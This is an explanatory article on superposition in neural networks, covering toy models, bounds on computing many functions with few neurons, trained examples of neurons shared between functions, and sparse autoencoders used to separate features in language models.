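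Two dimensions also leave unusually little room to keep features separate. Shi and colleagues give a bound under which the squared overlap between n directions of length 1 in m dimensions must average at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For five directions in a plane, this minimum is 0.375, which the pentagon achieves, giving a typical overlap of 0.61. With 2,500 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the ratio of features to dimensions is the same, but the typical overlap can be as low as 0.024. Small overlaps can still add up if many features are active at once.

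### What sharing does to ablation

In the two-unit layer described earlier, removing one signal's direction left the other signal intact because the two directions were at right angles. The pentagon's directions are not at right angles, so removing one weakens the other signals. If an experimenter removes A's direction and then presents C alone, the readout for C falls from 0.691 to 0.036, and B reads 0.25 even though it is absent. If the experimenter presents B alone instead, its readout falls only to 0.595.

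A and C have different directions, but the directions overlap, so removing A's also damages C. An experimenter who saw only that damage might wrongly conclude that A and C depend on a common mechanism. With more dimensions, removing one direction can have much smaller side effects, but it still has some as long as the directions overlap. Under superposition, features with overlapping directions can therefore be only approximately separated into subspaces.

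### Which features end up together

Elhage and colleagues also varied which features occurred together. Features that never did tended to take opposite directions, while features that always did ended up at right angles if there was enough room and side by side if there was not. With even less room, the model merged them into one. The pentagon shows why the arrangement matters, since the model can read two neighbouring features correctly when both are active, but two active features 144 degrees apart cancel each other out. The spread of a car signal over dog detectors in InceptionV1 fits this pattern if training photographs seldom showed both cars and dogs.

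The two dimensions of the pentagon are not strictly neurons, because no function acts on either of them separately, as is also the case with word embeddings. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and trained models with ten features and five units. When the features were common, each unit represented one feature. As the features became rarer, more units represented several, and some models contained both kinds.

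These results are the closest match to 4e:55, but one weakness is that the hidden ReLU does not help the model copy features. Elhage and colleagues found that the model avoids the ReLU's effect whenever possible, for example by using positive biases to keep the units in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. They also trained 1,000 models for each setting and showed the best one, so a typical run may look less tidy. They consider it very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks, and are especially doubtful about the geometric shapes.

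### Polysemantic units without a shortage of room

Several other causes can produce units like 4e:55, even if the network has enough units for all its features. One is a rotation that spreads features at right angles over several units, as in the earlier example with two signals. This can also happen as part of a useful computation. Since

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

a network can multiply two numbers by squaring their sum and their difference. The units that do the squaring respond to both x and y, so they look polysemantic to an observer who varies x and y one at a time, though there are only two features.

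A second cause is chance. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied networks with at least as many units as features. The random weights at the start of training can link several features more strongly to the same unit than to others. Pressure towards sparse activity, or noise during training, can then keep those features on that unit. Lecomte and colleagues call the result incidental polysemanticity. They derived it in simplified networks and observed it in trained ones.

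Such collisions need not be rare. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 units, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit. We should then expect about five pairs to share one, even though about nine tenths of the units would be unused. Real training is less random than this, but the calculation shows that a few polysemantic units are weak evidence that a network is short of space.

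A network could also use a compositional code, in which each whole pattern of activity has its own meaning. Suppose the three units from the cat, car and boat example can only be on or off, and (1, 1, 1) stands for a teapot. Each unit then responds to three unrelated objects. A photograph of a cat and a car turns on all three units, which is the pattern for a teapot. Under superposition, by contrast, the vector for two objects is the sum of their separate vectors. A compositional code can be very compact if only one object appears at a time, but it's unclear how often training produces one.

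In language models, some units may look polysemantic because of how people group the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs that seem to show several concepts in one neuron may share a word. For instance, a neuron that responds to sentences about rivers and sentences about money may just be responding to the word "bank". *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) notes that language models split rare words into fragments, and the same fragment can occur in words with different meanings.

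Researchers usually decide what a unit responds to by collecting the inputs that excite it most and looking for a common theme. Shi and colleagues report that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) did this for both trained neurons and random directions, and found coherent themes about equally often. One plausible reason is that real data contain clusters of similar inputs, so the most extreme inputs along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. A theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit or direction plays a special role in the network.

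### Telling the causes apart

If we knew a network's features and their directions, we could distinguish these causes with a few measurements.

| Cause | Features and directions | When two features that share a unit are both present |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | More features than dimensions, with overlapping directions | The readouts interfere |
| Rotation | No more features than dimensions, with directions at right angles | Both readouts are correct |
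| Incidental sharing | No more features than dimensions, but some directions overlap | The readouts interfere |
| Compositional code | Patterns that do not add up | The pattern may stand for something else |

The most direct test for superposition is to count the features a readout can recover from a layer and compare that count with the layer's number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that the count depends on how much error is tolerated and what type of readout is allowed. But once those are fixed, a count above the number of dimensions would rule out both rotation and a layer with spare dimensions.

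If the count is below that number, retraining the network from different random weights may still help distinguish superposition from accidental grouping. Accidental groupings should change between runs. Superposition should make similar groupings more likely when the training data stay the same, because the groupings in the toy models depended strongly on which features occurred together. Researchers should also run every test on random directions, since a result that holds for those is not specific to the network's features.

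In a trained network, both the features and their directions are unknown, so researchers have to estimate them, usually with methods that already assume features are sparse and lie along directions. A long list of estimated features does not by itself show that the network has that many, because the method may have split one feature into several.

### Evidence from trained networks since 2025

Superposition is the leading explanation of polysemantic units, but researchers still treat it as a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses it among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from rotation or training noise.

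Counting the neurons that two classes of text share doesn't show whether those neurons respond to unrelated things. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* compared the 30 per cent of neurons in the language model GPT-2 that respond most strongly to each class. For positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset, the overlap was more than 60 per cent. Two random sets of this size would share about 30 per cent. Both classes are also English texts about films, so many of the shared neurons may respond to things the classes have in common.

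Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, found that two networks can represent the same features but have less similar activations because they pack those features into their units differently. By their formula, if two networks each squeeze the same 1,000 features into 100 units through independent random weights, a standard similarity score will be about 0.09, where 1 is the maximum. In simulations, the similarity recovered once they extracted the features from the activations.

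Liu and colleagues then compared existing vision and language models. They estimated features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions. The estimated features were more similar across models than the raw activations were, as superposition predicts. Rotation alone does not predict this, because rotating features that are all equally strong and at right angles leaves the similarity score unchanged. The evidence is still indirect, because the autoencoders may not have found the networks' own features. They may also have discarded activity in which the networks differed.

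Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how language models improve with size. In their toy model, random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the error from interference falls in proportion. In openly available language models, they found that the error fell roughly as 1/m to the power 0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. Shi and colleagues caution that this analysis treated each token as a feature and examined only the output layer. The analysis therefore doesn't show what happens in the hidden layers, where polysemantic neurons are.

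Superposition might also explain adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer. A small change can slightly activate many overlapping features, and their interference can add up at one readout. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this in small networks with known features, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the layer was wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that networks trained to resist attacks have less superposition, but Bereska and colleagues (2025) found that such training can increase the estimated number of features.

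A more direct approach is to give a network more units and see whether they become less mixed. Kong and colleagues (2026) split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On tasks built from Boolean functions, the units became less polysemantic and the network more accurate, with the largest gains where many features had shared a unit. We would expect this if a shortage of units had caused the sharing, but chance collisions also become rarer when there are more units, so the experiment does not separate superposition from incidental polysemanticity.

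## A hundred functions from fifty neurons

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues store more features than they have dimensions, but they only have to reproduce those features. A network that translates text or recognises dogs also has to compute new features from those it already has. Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions than a layer has units, by sharing the units among the functions. Only nonlinear functions count, because a weighted sum of the inputs doesn't need any hidden units.

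### Why storing is easier than computing

To store m on-off features, a layer needs m directions that overlap only slightly. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If only a few features are active at once, about log m neurons can therefore store m features. Doubling the number of neurons roughly squares the number of features they can store.

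Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing requires many more neurons. In one example, a network copies m inputs to m outputs in a chosen order. There are m! possible orders, and the same architecture must be able to produce each of them, given the right weights. Different orders need different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits, which is close to m log₂ m for large m. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs on the order of m log m weights or more. A layer of n neurons that feeds another layer of the same size has n² weights, so with a fixed number of layers, n must be at least on the order of √(m log m).

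Storage avoids this requirement because an activation vector only has to identify the features active on one input. Identifying two active features out of a million takes about 39 bits. Specifying one ordering of a million outputs takes about 18.5 million bits, and the weights have to hold all of those bits.

The same bound applies to a network that must compute any chosen list of m pairwise ANDs. It holds for every activation function, even if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of the test inputs that is less than half. The results below are for a million features or functions, with base-2 logarithms and all constants ignored.

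| Task | Formula | For m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Store m features | log m neurons | 20 neurons |
| Compute m functions, lower bound | √(m log m) neurons | 4,500 neurons |
| Compute m functions, lower bound | m log m parameters | 20 million parameters |
| Compute m functions, known construction | √m × log m neurons | 20,000 neurons |
| One neuron for each function | m neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |

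The missing constants could change these numbers a lot, so the table shows only how fast each quantity grows. Computing a million functions takes far more neurons than storing a million features, but sharing neurons between functions could still take far fewer than giving each function its own.

The construction in the table is also by Adler and Shavit. It makes no errors and has a fixed number of layers, but it assumes that at most two inputs are active at once. With v active inputs, the network must be larger by a factor on the order of v × 2^v × log m. For ten active inputs, v × 2^v alone is 10,240.

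Shi and colleagues point out that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every list of functions in the class. A network built for one particular list can be smaller. For instance, a network that always copies its inputs in their original order needs no bits to specify the order.

### How pairwise ANDs can share neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that computes the AND of every pair of its inputs. The obvious method is to give each pair a and b its own neuron, which computes ReLU(a + b − 1). With 1,000 inputs, this takes 499,500 neurons.

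In this construction, each neuron instead connects to a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1. It outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are on. A later layer reads a AND b by averaging the neurons that connect to both a and b.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each input connects to each neuron with a probability of 0.1. Each neuron then has about 100 inputs and takes part in about 4,950 ANDs, one for each pair of its inputs. About 100 neurons connect to both a and b. Of these, about 10 also connect to a third input, c, and about one connects to both c and a fourth input, d.

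| Inputs that are on | Outputs of the 100 neurons | Readout for a AND b |
|---|---|---|
| a | All are 0 | 0 |
| a and b | All are 1 | 1 |
| a and c | 10 are 1, the rest 0 | 0.1 |
| c and d | 1 is 1, the rest 0 | 0.01 |
| a, b and c | 10 are 2, the rest 1 | 1.1 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in every row. If at most two inputs are on together, random connections will almost certainly compute all 499,500 ANDs correctly, with a fiftieth of the neurons the obvious method needs. But each further active input adds about 0.1 of interference. If a is on, b is off and five other inputs are on, the readout averages 0.5, so the threshold is no longer reliable.

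No neuron in this network is dedicated to a single AND. Silencing a neuron would change about 4,950 readouts by about 1 per cent each, so an experimenter who silenced neurons one at a time would find no separate part for a AND b.

Hänni and colleagues proved that the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m. This result concerns very large m and reveals little about networks of ordinary size. Shi and colleagues calculate that the formula's main term, (log₂ m)⁸, is about 25 billion for a million inputs. That is fewer than the 500 billion pairs of inputs, but the term must also be divided by the square of the permitted error.

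When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the network has to work from approximate values and needs more neurons, about the square root of m. It still computes about m²/2 ANDs with far fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's lower bound seems to allow, because the two results concern different tasks. The set of all pairs is a single fixed task, whereas the lower bound is for a network that must be able to compute any list of ANDs. A fair comparison also has to count the readout weights, which select a particular AND.

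In a network with many layers, small errors in one layer can also grow in the next. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that correct these errors. They estimate that a circuit with m values at each step then needs about m^(2/3) neurons per layer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 neurons per layer for a million values.

Adler and Shavit remove the errors with thresholds. They also give each AND, rather than each input, its own random set of neurons, and connect both inputs of the AND to that set. This works well if each input takes part in only a few ANDs. For inputs that take part in many (more than about 32, if there are a million ANDs), they go back to one random set per input. Adler and colleagues reported in 2025 that small networks trained on lists of ANDs develop the arrangement with one set per AND.

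### A network that seemed to compute a hundred functions

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that looked like a simple case of computation in superposition. It had 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons, and it had to compute the ReLU of every input. Each input was usually zero and otherwise had a random value between −1 and 1.

With one neuron per function, such a network can compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. When the input x of an ignored function is not zero, the average squared error is

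½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.167.

The average over all 100 functions is half of that, or 0.083. Braun and colleagues' network had a lower loss, which they took as evidence that it computed more than 50 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues reported another explanation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), first presented at a workshop in 2025. The original network represented its inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carried these directions past the neurons to the output, where the network read each input back along its own direction. Such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so each output also received a little of every other active input.

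The 50 neurons could reduce the loss by correcting these leaks. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the whole arrangement is equivalent to training a plain network, with no residual connection, on the labels

y = ReLU(x) + Mx.

The mixing matrix M contains the overlaps between the directions, so the labels include something besides the 100 ReLU functions, and a network can lower its loss by fitting part of Mx.

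When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the loss of 0.083 on sparse inputs. To test whether the mixing term only helps training find a solution that would then work without it, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on labels without mixing. Its loss immediately went back to 0.083. They also replaced M with random matrices and varied the size of the entries. The advantage grew with entry size up to about 0.03 and then shrank.

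The trained weights also fit this explanation. The directions that the neurons read from and write to lie mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where the mixing term is strongest. Bhagat and colleagues then built weights by hand from M alone, and these also achieved a loss below 0.083, though the trained network's loss was lower still. They did not explain the full mechanism, and Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, the advantage disappeared without the mixing term, so the low loss was not good evidence that the network computed 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

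### Changing the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) The new network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons and 100 outputs. Each input is nonzero with a probability of 0.02, so two are active on average.

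Training with the usual squared error produced a network that computes only 50 of the 100 functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error and changed nothing else about the task. The new network computes all 100 functions about equally well.

A simple calculation shows why the exponent can matter. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and ignore another, with errors of 0 and 1, or share its neurons and have an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 without sharing and 1.28 with it, so separate neurons give the lower loss. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.82, so sharing gives the lower loss.

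To measure how evenly the error is spread, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the error across the 100 functions by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the functions have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 under squared error and 0.031 under the fourth power. They also tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8, and the ratio was always below 0.05, with almost no variation between training runs. So every exponent they tried above 2 led to sharing, not just the fourth power.

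They compared the trained network with three others that do not share neurons in this way.

| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Computes 50 functions and ignores the rest | 28 |
| The same, with a constant added to the ignored outputs | 26 |
| Random weights | 56 |

The labels have no mixing term, so mixing cannot explain the advantage this time.

### A code of five to seven neurons

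Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does it. The weights from the inputs to the neurons fall into two groups, with averages of 0.34 and −0.02. Each input has a large positive weight to between five and seven neurons and a small negative weight to the others. They call the set of neurons with large positive weights the input's codeword. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 inputs.

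If one input is positive and the rest are zero, only the neurons in its codeword become active, because the small negative weights keep the others at zero. A negative input reverses the signs, so the codeword neurons stay at zero and the others become only slightly active. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them, so each output depends mostly on the neurons in its own codeword.

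Fifty neurons give 2,118,760 possible codewords of five neurons each, and two random codewords share half a neuron on average. When two inputs are active, their codewords therefore share few neurons or none. The overlaps still cause some interference, including nonzero values in the many outputs that should be zero. The network reduces this interference by making all its outputs too small. For a lone positive input, the output is about 81 per cent of the correct value.

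The codeword swap test checks whether the choice of neurons determines which function the network reports. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim recorded the activities of one input's codeword neurons, placed them on the codeword neurons of another input, and looked at which output was largest. They did this for every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, and the largest output always belonged to the second input. Which function the network reports therefore depends on which neurons are active together, not on their exact activities.

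Given the list of codewords, three numbers describe most of the rest of the network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced every large input weight with one value and every small input weight with another. They set the output weights to the pseudoinverse multiplied by a third value. The resulting network's loss is only 1.13 times that of the trained network, which has 10,000 separate weights.

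They also replaced the trained codewords with sets of five neurons that they chose themselves. Random sets gave 1.90 times the trained loss. Sets that overlapped as little as possible, with every neuron in the same number of sets, gave 1.12 times the trained loss. So it hardly matters which neurons a function gets, as long as its codeword overlaps little with the others.

It is still partly unexplained why the large weights differ in size. Making them equal increases the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But the best weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, so that can't be the whole reason.

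Gibson found a similar code at about the same time. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), he trained a small ReLU network to mark the few active items in a large vocabulary. A Bloom filter records a set compactly in a row of bits. Each item has a few positions in the row, and adding the item turns those bits on. An item counts as present if all its bits are on. For example, if A has positions 1, 4 and 6 and B has positions 2, 4 and 7, then adding both makes an item with positions 1, 2 and 7 look present even if it was never added.

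Gibson's network gives each item a sparse pattern of neurons and reads the output from the combined pattern. His task differs from the ReLU task because the network outputs a fixed value for each active item, no matter how strongly that item is active. Gibson could not fully explain the trained network either, but the two studies suggest that this type of code is not specific to one task.

### Same task, different units

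The network trained on squared error uses a separate neuron for each of the 50 functions it computes, so silencing one neuron would remove one function and leave the other 49 unaffected. In the network trained on the fourth power of the error, silencing one neuron should weaken 10 to 12 functions by somewhat less than a fifth each. Both networks have the same number of neurons, the same inputs and the same target functions, so the training objective determined whether functions got their own neurons.

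The network trained on the fourth power does not have cleanly separate subspaces either, because a hundred directions in 50 dimensions have to overlap. Their typical overlap is at least 0.10, according to the bound for stored features.

A separate group (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found the same contrast between losses in 400 small networks. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* compares the interference in each network with the lowest possible average for its size. After training with fourth powers, interference with the best linear readout was within 0.02 per cent of the minimum. After training with squared error, it was 19 to 32 times the minimum. The effect of the loss is therefore not limited to one network of 50 neurons, though the study used a single family of tasks and at most 400 neurons. Random directions also come very close to the minimum, so the low interference doesn't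 show that training found an especially efficient code.

Sharing can still occur under squared error, as it did in the toy models of stored features, but those models shared dimensions only when they had a ReLU at the output. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute the absolute value of each input, which would take two ReLU neurons per input without sharing. Shi and colleagues describe how some of its neurons cancelled interference from others, and how a ReLU at the output removed what was left below zero. The effect of a loss on sharing therefore depends on the task and the rest of the network.

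### Sharing when there are enough neurons

A network may share neurons between functions even when it has enough to give each function its own. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute all 4,950 ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three inputs active at a time. A separate layer of weights read each AND from the neurons. Every neuron in the trained networks had a substantial weight for every input and contributed to every AND, unlike in Hänni and colleagues' construction, where each neuron ignores most inputs.

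In a typical neuron, about three quarters of the weights were near 0.1 and the rest were near −0.25. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four groups by their weights on a and b. Newgas illustrates the groups' outputs with a bias of 0.05, leaving out the other inputs.

| a | b | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
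| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get a AND b, the readout adds the groups with two equal weights, subtracts the groups with unequal weights and multiplies the result by 4. This gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 in the last row and 0 in the other rows. The same neurons can also compute XOR with a different readout, which adds the groups with unequal weights, subtracts twice the group with two negative weights and multiplies the result by 20/3.

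Other active inputs add noise to every neuron, and the readout reduces it by averaging over many neurons. Newgas estimates that, for a fixed number of active inputs, the variance of the remaining noise falls roughly as 1/d, where d is the number of neurons. For Hänni and colleagues' construction, it falls more slowly, at about 1/√d. The estimate relies on several unproven approximations, but it gives a plausible reason for the dense solution.

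Networks still learned a dense solution, with ANDs sharing neurons, when they had 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own neuron and make no errors. Newgas trained them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The ReLU network trained on squared error had too few neurons for its functions but did not share them. A shortage of neurons is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing, at least in networks this small.

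### Counting errors or forbidding them

The width a network needs also depends on what counts as success. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated how many dimensions a vector needs for a layer to read every pairwise AND from it. The vector stores m on-off features along random directions, k of which are active. Each AND has its own threshold unit, so the calculation is about the size of the stored vector, not how hidden neurons are shared.

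Requiring the average number of wrong ANDs to approach zero is stricter than requiring the chance of any error to approach zero, because errors come in groups. Each feature takes part in many ANDs, so one badly read feature can make many of them wrong at once. If 99.9 per cent of cases have no errors and the rest have a million each, the average is still 1,000 errors per case.

Li and colleagues found the exact leading term for both requirements, both for a threshold halfway between the values for one and two active inputs and for the best possible threshold. If k is extremely small compared with m, the number of dimensions is a constant times k log m, with natural logarithms. The last two columns give that constant and the fuller formula's result for a million features with ten active.

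| Requirement | Threshold | Constant for very small k | Dimensions for m = 1,000,000 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors near zero | Halfway | 16 | 2,580 |
| Average number of errors near zero | Best | 4 | 1,520 |
| Almost never any error | Halfway | 8 | 2,190 |
| Almost never any error | Best | 2 | 1,370 |

For extremely small k, forbidding errors takes half as many dimensions as counting them. In the example with ten active features, it takes only 10 to 15 per cent fewer. The formulas are for very large k and m, so the numbers in the last column are approximate.

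These widths are below the lower bound of 4,500 neurons for computing a million functions, even though there are about 500 billion ANDs here. They can be smaller because each AND has its own unit after the stored vector. Li and colleagues count the dimensions needed to supply those units with information, whereas Adler and Shavit count the neurons in a network that keeps its results in superposition.

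### From small networks to large ones

The trained networks that share neurons are all small, their inputs are mostly off, and they compute functions much simpler than translation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried a larger version, with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons. It also spread its errors evenly, with a ratio of standard deviation to mean of 0.06, but they did not check whether it used the same type of code. They also leave open whether sharing arises in networks with several layers. Because they know how the small network works, they plan to use it to test methods that decompose the weights of trained networks.

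Sparsity seems to be essential. In Newgas's experiments with 100 inputs, the solution began to break down at about ten active inputs, especially in networks with few neurons. Some of these networks returned 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs instead of computing AND. Bhagat and colleagues saw a similar change in the ReLU task. When each input was active at least a fifth of the time, the network tended to compute only half the functions, using one neuron for each. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a large share of the features in real networks are sparse.

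Testing a large network for computation in superposition takes more than finding a readout that works. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains every pairwise AND in a readable form, as long as the inputs are sparse. Newgas saw something similar when he froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. A researcher may therefore be able to read "French and about dogs" from a language model's neurons even if the model never learned to compute that combination and its later layers never use it. To find out whether later layers use it, the researcher has to change the neurons' activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

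## Separating features that share neurons in language models

A language model's neurons often respond to several unrelated features, so an engineer looking for one part that stands for "French text" usually won't find it in a single neuron. The engineer can instead search a trained model's activations for directions that each carry a single feature. This leaves the model unchanged, but the results may partly reflect the search method. Engineers can also constrain training so that fewer features share each neuron, which gives clearer parts but produces a different and much less capable model.

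### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most searches use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. Each direction has a latent, a number that gives its amount in the sum. Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because it is an open question whether a latent matches any feature of the model.

To train an SAE, researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector h of one layer at every token. The encoder turns h into latents:

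z = ReLU(Uh + b).

Each latent is therefore a ReLU unit, with one row of U as its weights. The rest of the SAE multiplies each latent by its direction and adds up the results to reconstruct h:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_nd_n + c.

The directions d₁ to d_n have length 1, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts U, b, c and the directions to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. The researcher chooses the number of latents, n, which is usually many times the number of dimensions.

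Suppose a layer with two dimensions carries three features along directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Let the rows of U be these directions and the biases be zero. If only the first feature is present, with the value 2, then h = (2, 0). The encoder's weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1, so the latents are (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. Each coordinate of h responds to at least two features, but each latent responds to only one.

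Without the penalty, the latents would not be unique. The three directions add up to zero, so latents of (3, 1, 1) give the same reconstruction as (2, 0, 0). The penalty is 5λ for the first set and 2λ for the second, so training favours the sparser description. The penalty also makes the latents too small. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the lone latent is 1.9 rather than 2. Some newer designs drop the penalty. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the k largest latents at each token.

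As in the toy models, this works only if the features are sparse. If the first two features both have the value 2, the encoder returns (1, 1, 0), which is half the true values.

### From 4,096 latents to 34 million

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer. Transformers are the networks behind most current language models. Their attention heads move information between tokens, and their neurons process the vector at each token. This transformer had 512 neurons, and the dictionary Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 latents. Many latents responded to one recognisable kind of text, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

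In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In the largest dictionary, only about 12 million latents ever became active.

One latent responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues held this latent at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form. The model answered that it was the bridge, instead of giving its usual answer that it had no physical form.

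### Reading, steering and using

The bridge experiment shows that adding a large amount of one direction can change what a model writes, but it does not show that the model itself relies on that direction. For example, suppose a layer has three units whose values (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (1, 1, 0) on French text and (0, 0, 0) on all other text, and a later unit determines whether the model replies in French by computing h₂ + h₃.

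An observer can tell perfectly from the first unit whether a text is French, but changing that unit has no effect on the reply. Only the second unit carries the information that the model uses, so silencing it on French text stops the model from replying in French. Raising the third unit to 1 on English text makes the model reply in French, but this unit is zero on all real text, so silencing it changes nothing.

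Unlike the third unit, the bridge latent is active on ordinary text about the bridge. But an effect seen at ten times the latent's normal maximum may not occur at normal values. To show that the model uses the latent, an experimenter would have to remove its normal activity on text about the bridge and see whether the model's answers get worse.

A part can also be easy to interpret when the model hardly depends on it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who found single neurons that detect French text. Ablating such a neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

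Similarly, the latents that are easiest to read are often poor choices for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output. In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model write about a given concept. SAE latents did worse than simple methods such as asking for the concept in the prompt. Defenders replied that the benchmark had used the wrong latents. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), choosing latents by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering scores. With this change, SAEs beat every other method that works on activations in one of the two layers tested, and reached 90.7 per cent of the best method's score in the other. A similar selection rule raised the average score for all three models in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

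Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, when a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents. But supervision removes part of the appeal of SAEs, which was that they could find features nobody had named in advance. The best selection rule is also unclear. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested selecting latents by both what activates them and how they affect the output. On 500 pairs of concepts and latents, this scored 30.5 per cent higher than selection by output effect alone and 23.2 per cent higher than no selection, so selection by output effect alone must have done slightly worse than no selection.

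All these results concern steering. They show that some latents can change behaviour, but leave open whether the model's own computation uses them.

### Is a dictionary a list of the model's parts?

A larger dictionary often divides a smaller dictionary's latents into several, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 latents, and three in a dictionary of 4,096, including one that responded more to digits and another that responded more to letters. If a dictionary listed the model's parts, we would instead expect a larger one to add missing parts and leave the others alone.

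Splitting can make one operation look like many. Shi and colleagues mention an example by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which every sum that a model can compute has its own latent. If we treated latents as parts, we would conclude that the model uses different parts to add 3 and 4 than to add 5 and 6. The researchers who released Gemma Scope, a public collection of over 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that 30 million latents would not prove that there were 30 million features.

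The sparsity penalty can also hide a feature inside another latent, a problem known as absorption. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "snake" along two directions at right angles, and both have the value 1 on the word "snake". If the penalty is λ per unit of activation, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along the combined direction needs a value of only √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a special latent for "snake", and the "begins with S" latent does not activate on that word. Turning off the "begins with S" latent would then leave the model's information about the first letter of "snake" intact, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model stores it elsewhere.

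Better SAE designs can reduce absorption. A Matryoshka SAE trains the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, so general latents in that part cannot depend on specialised latents outside it. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The absorption score for first letters fell from 0.49 to 0.05, while the dictionary explained two percentage points less of the variance in the activations.

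Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. About 30 per cent of the latents appeared in every run. At least some of the rest must depend on the starting weights as well as on the model.

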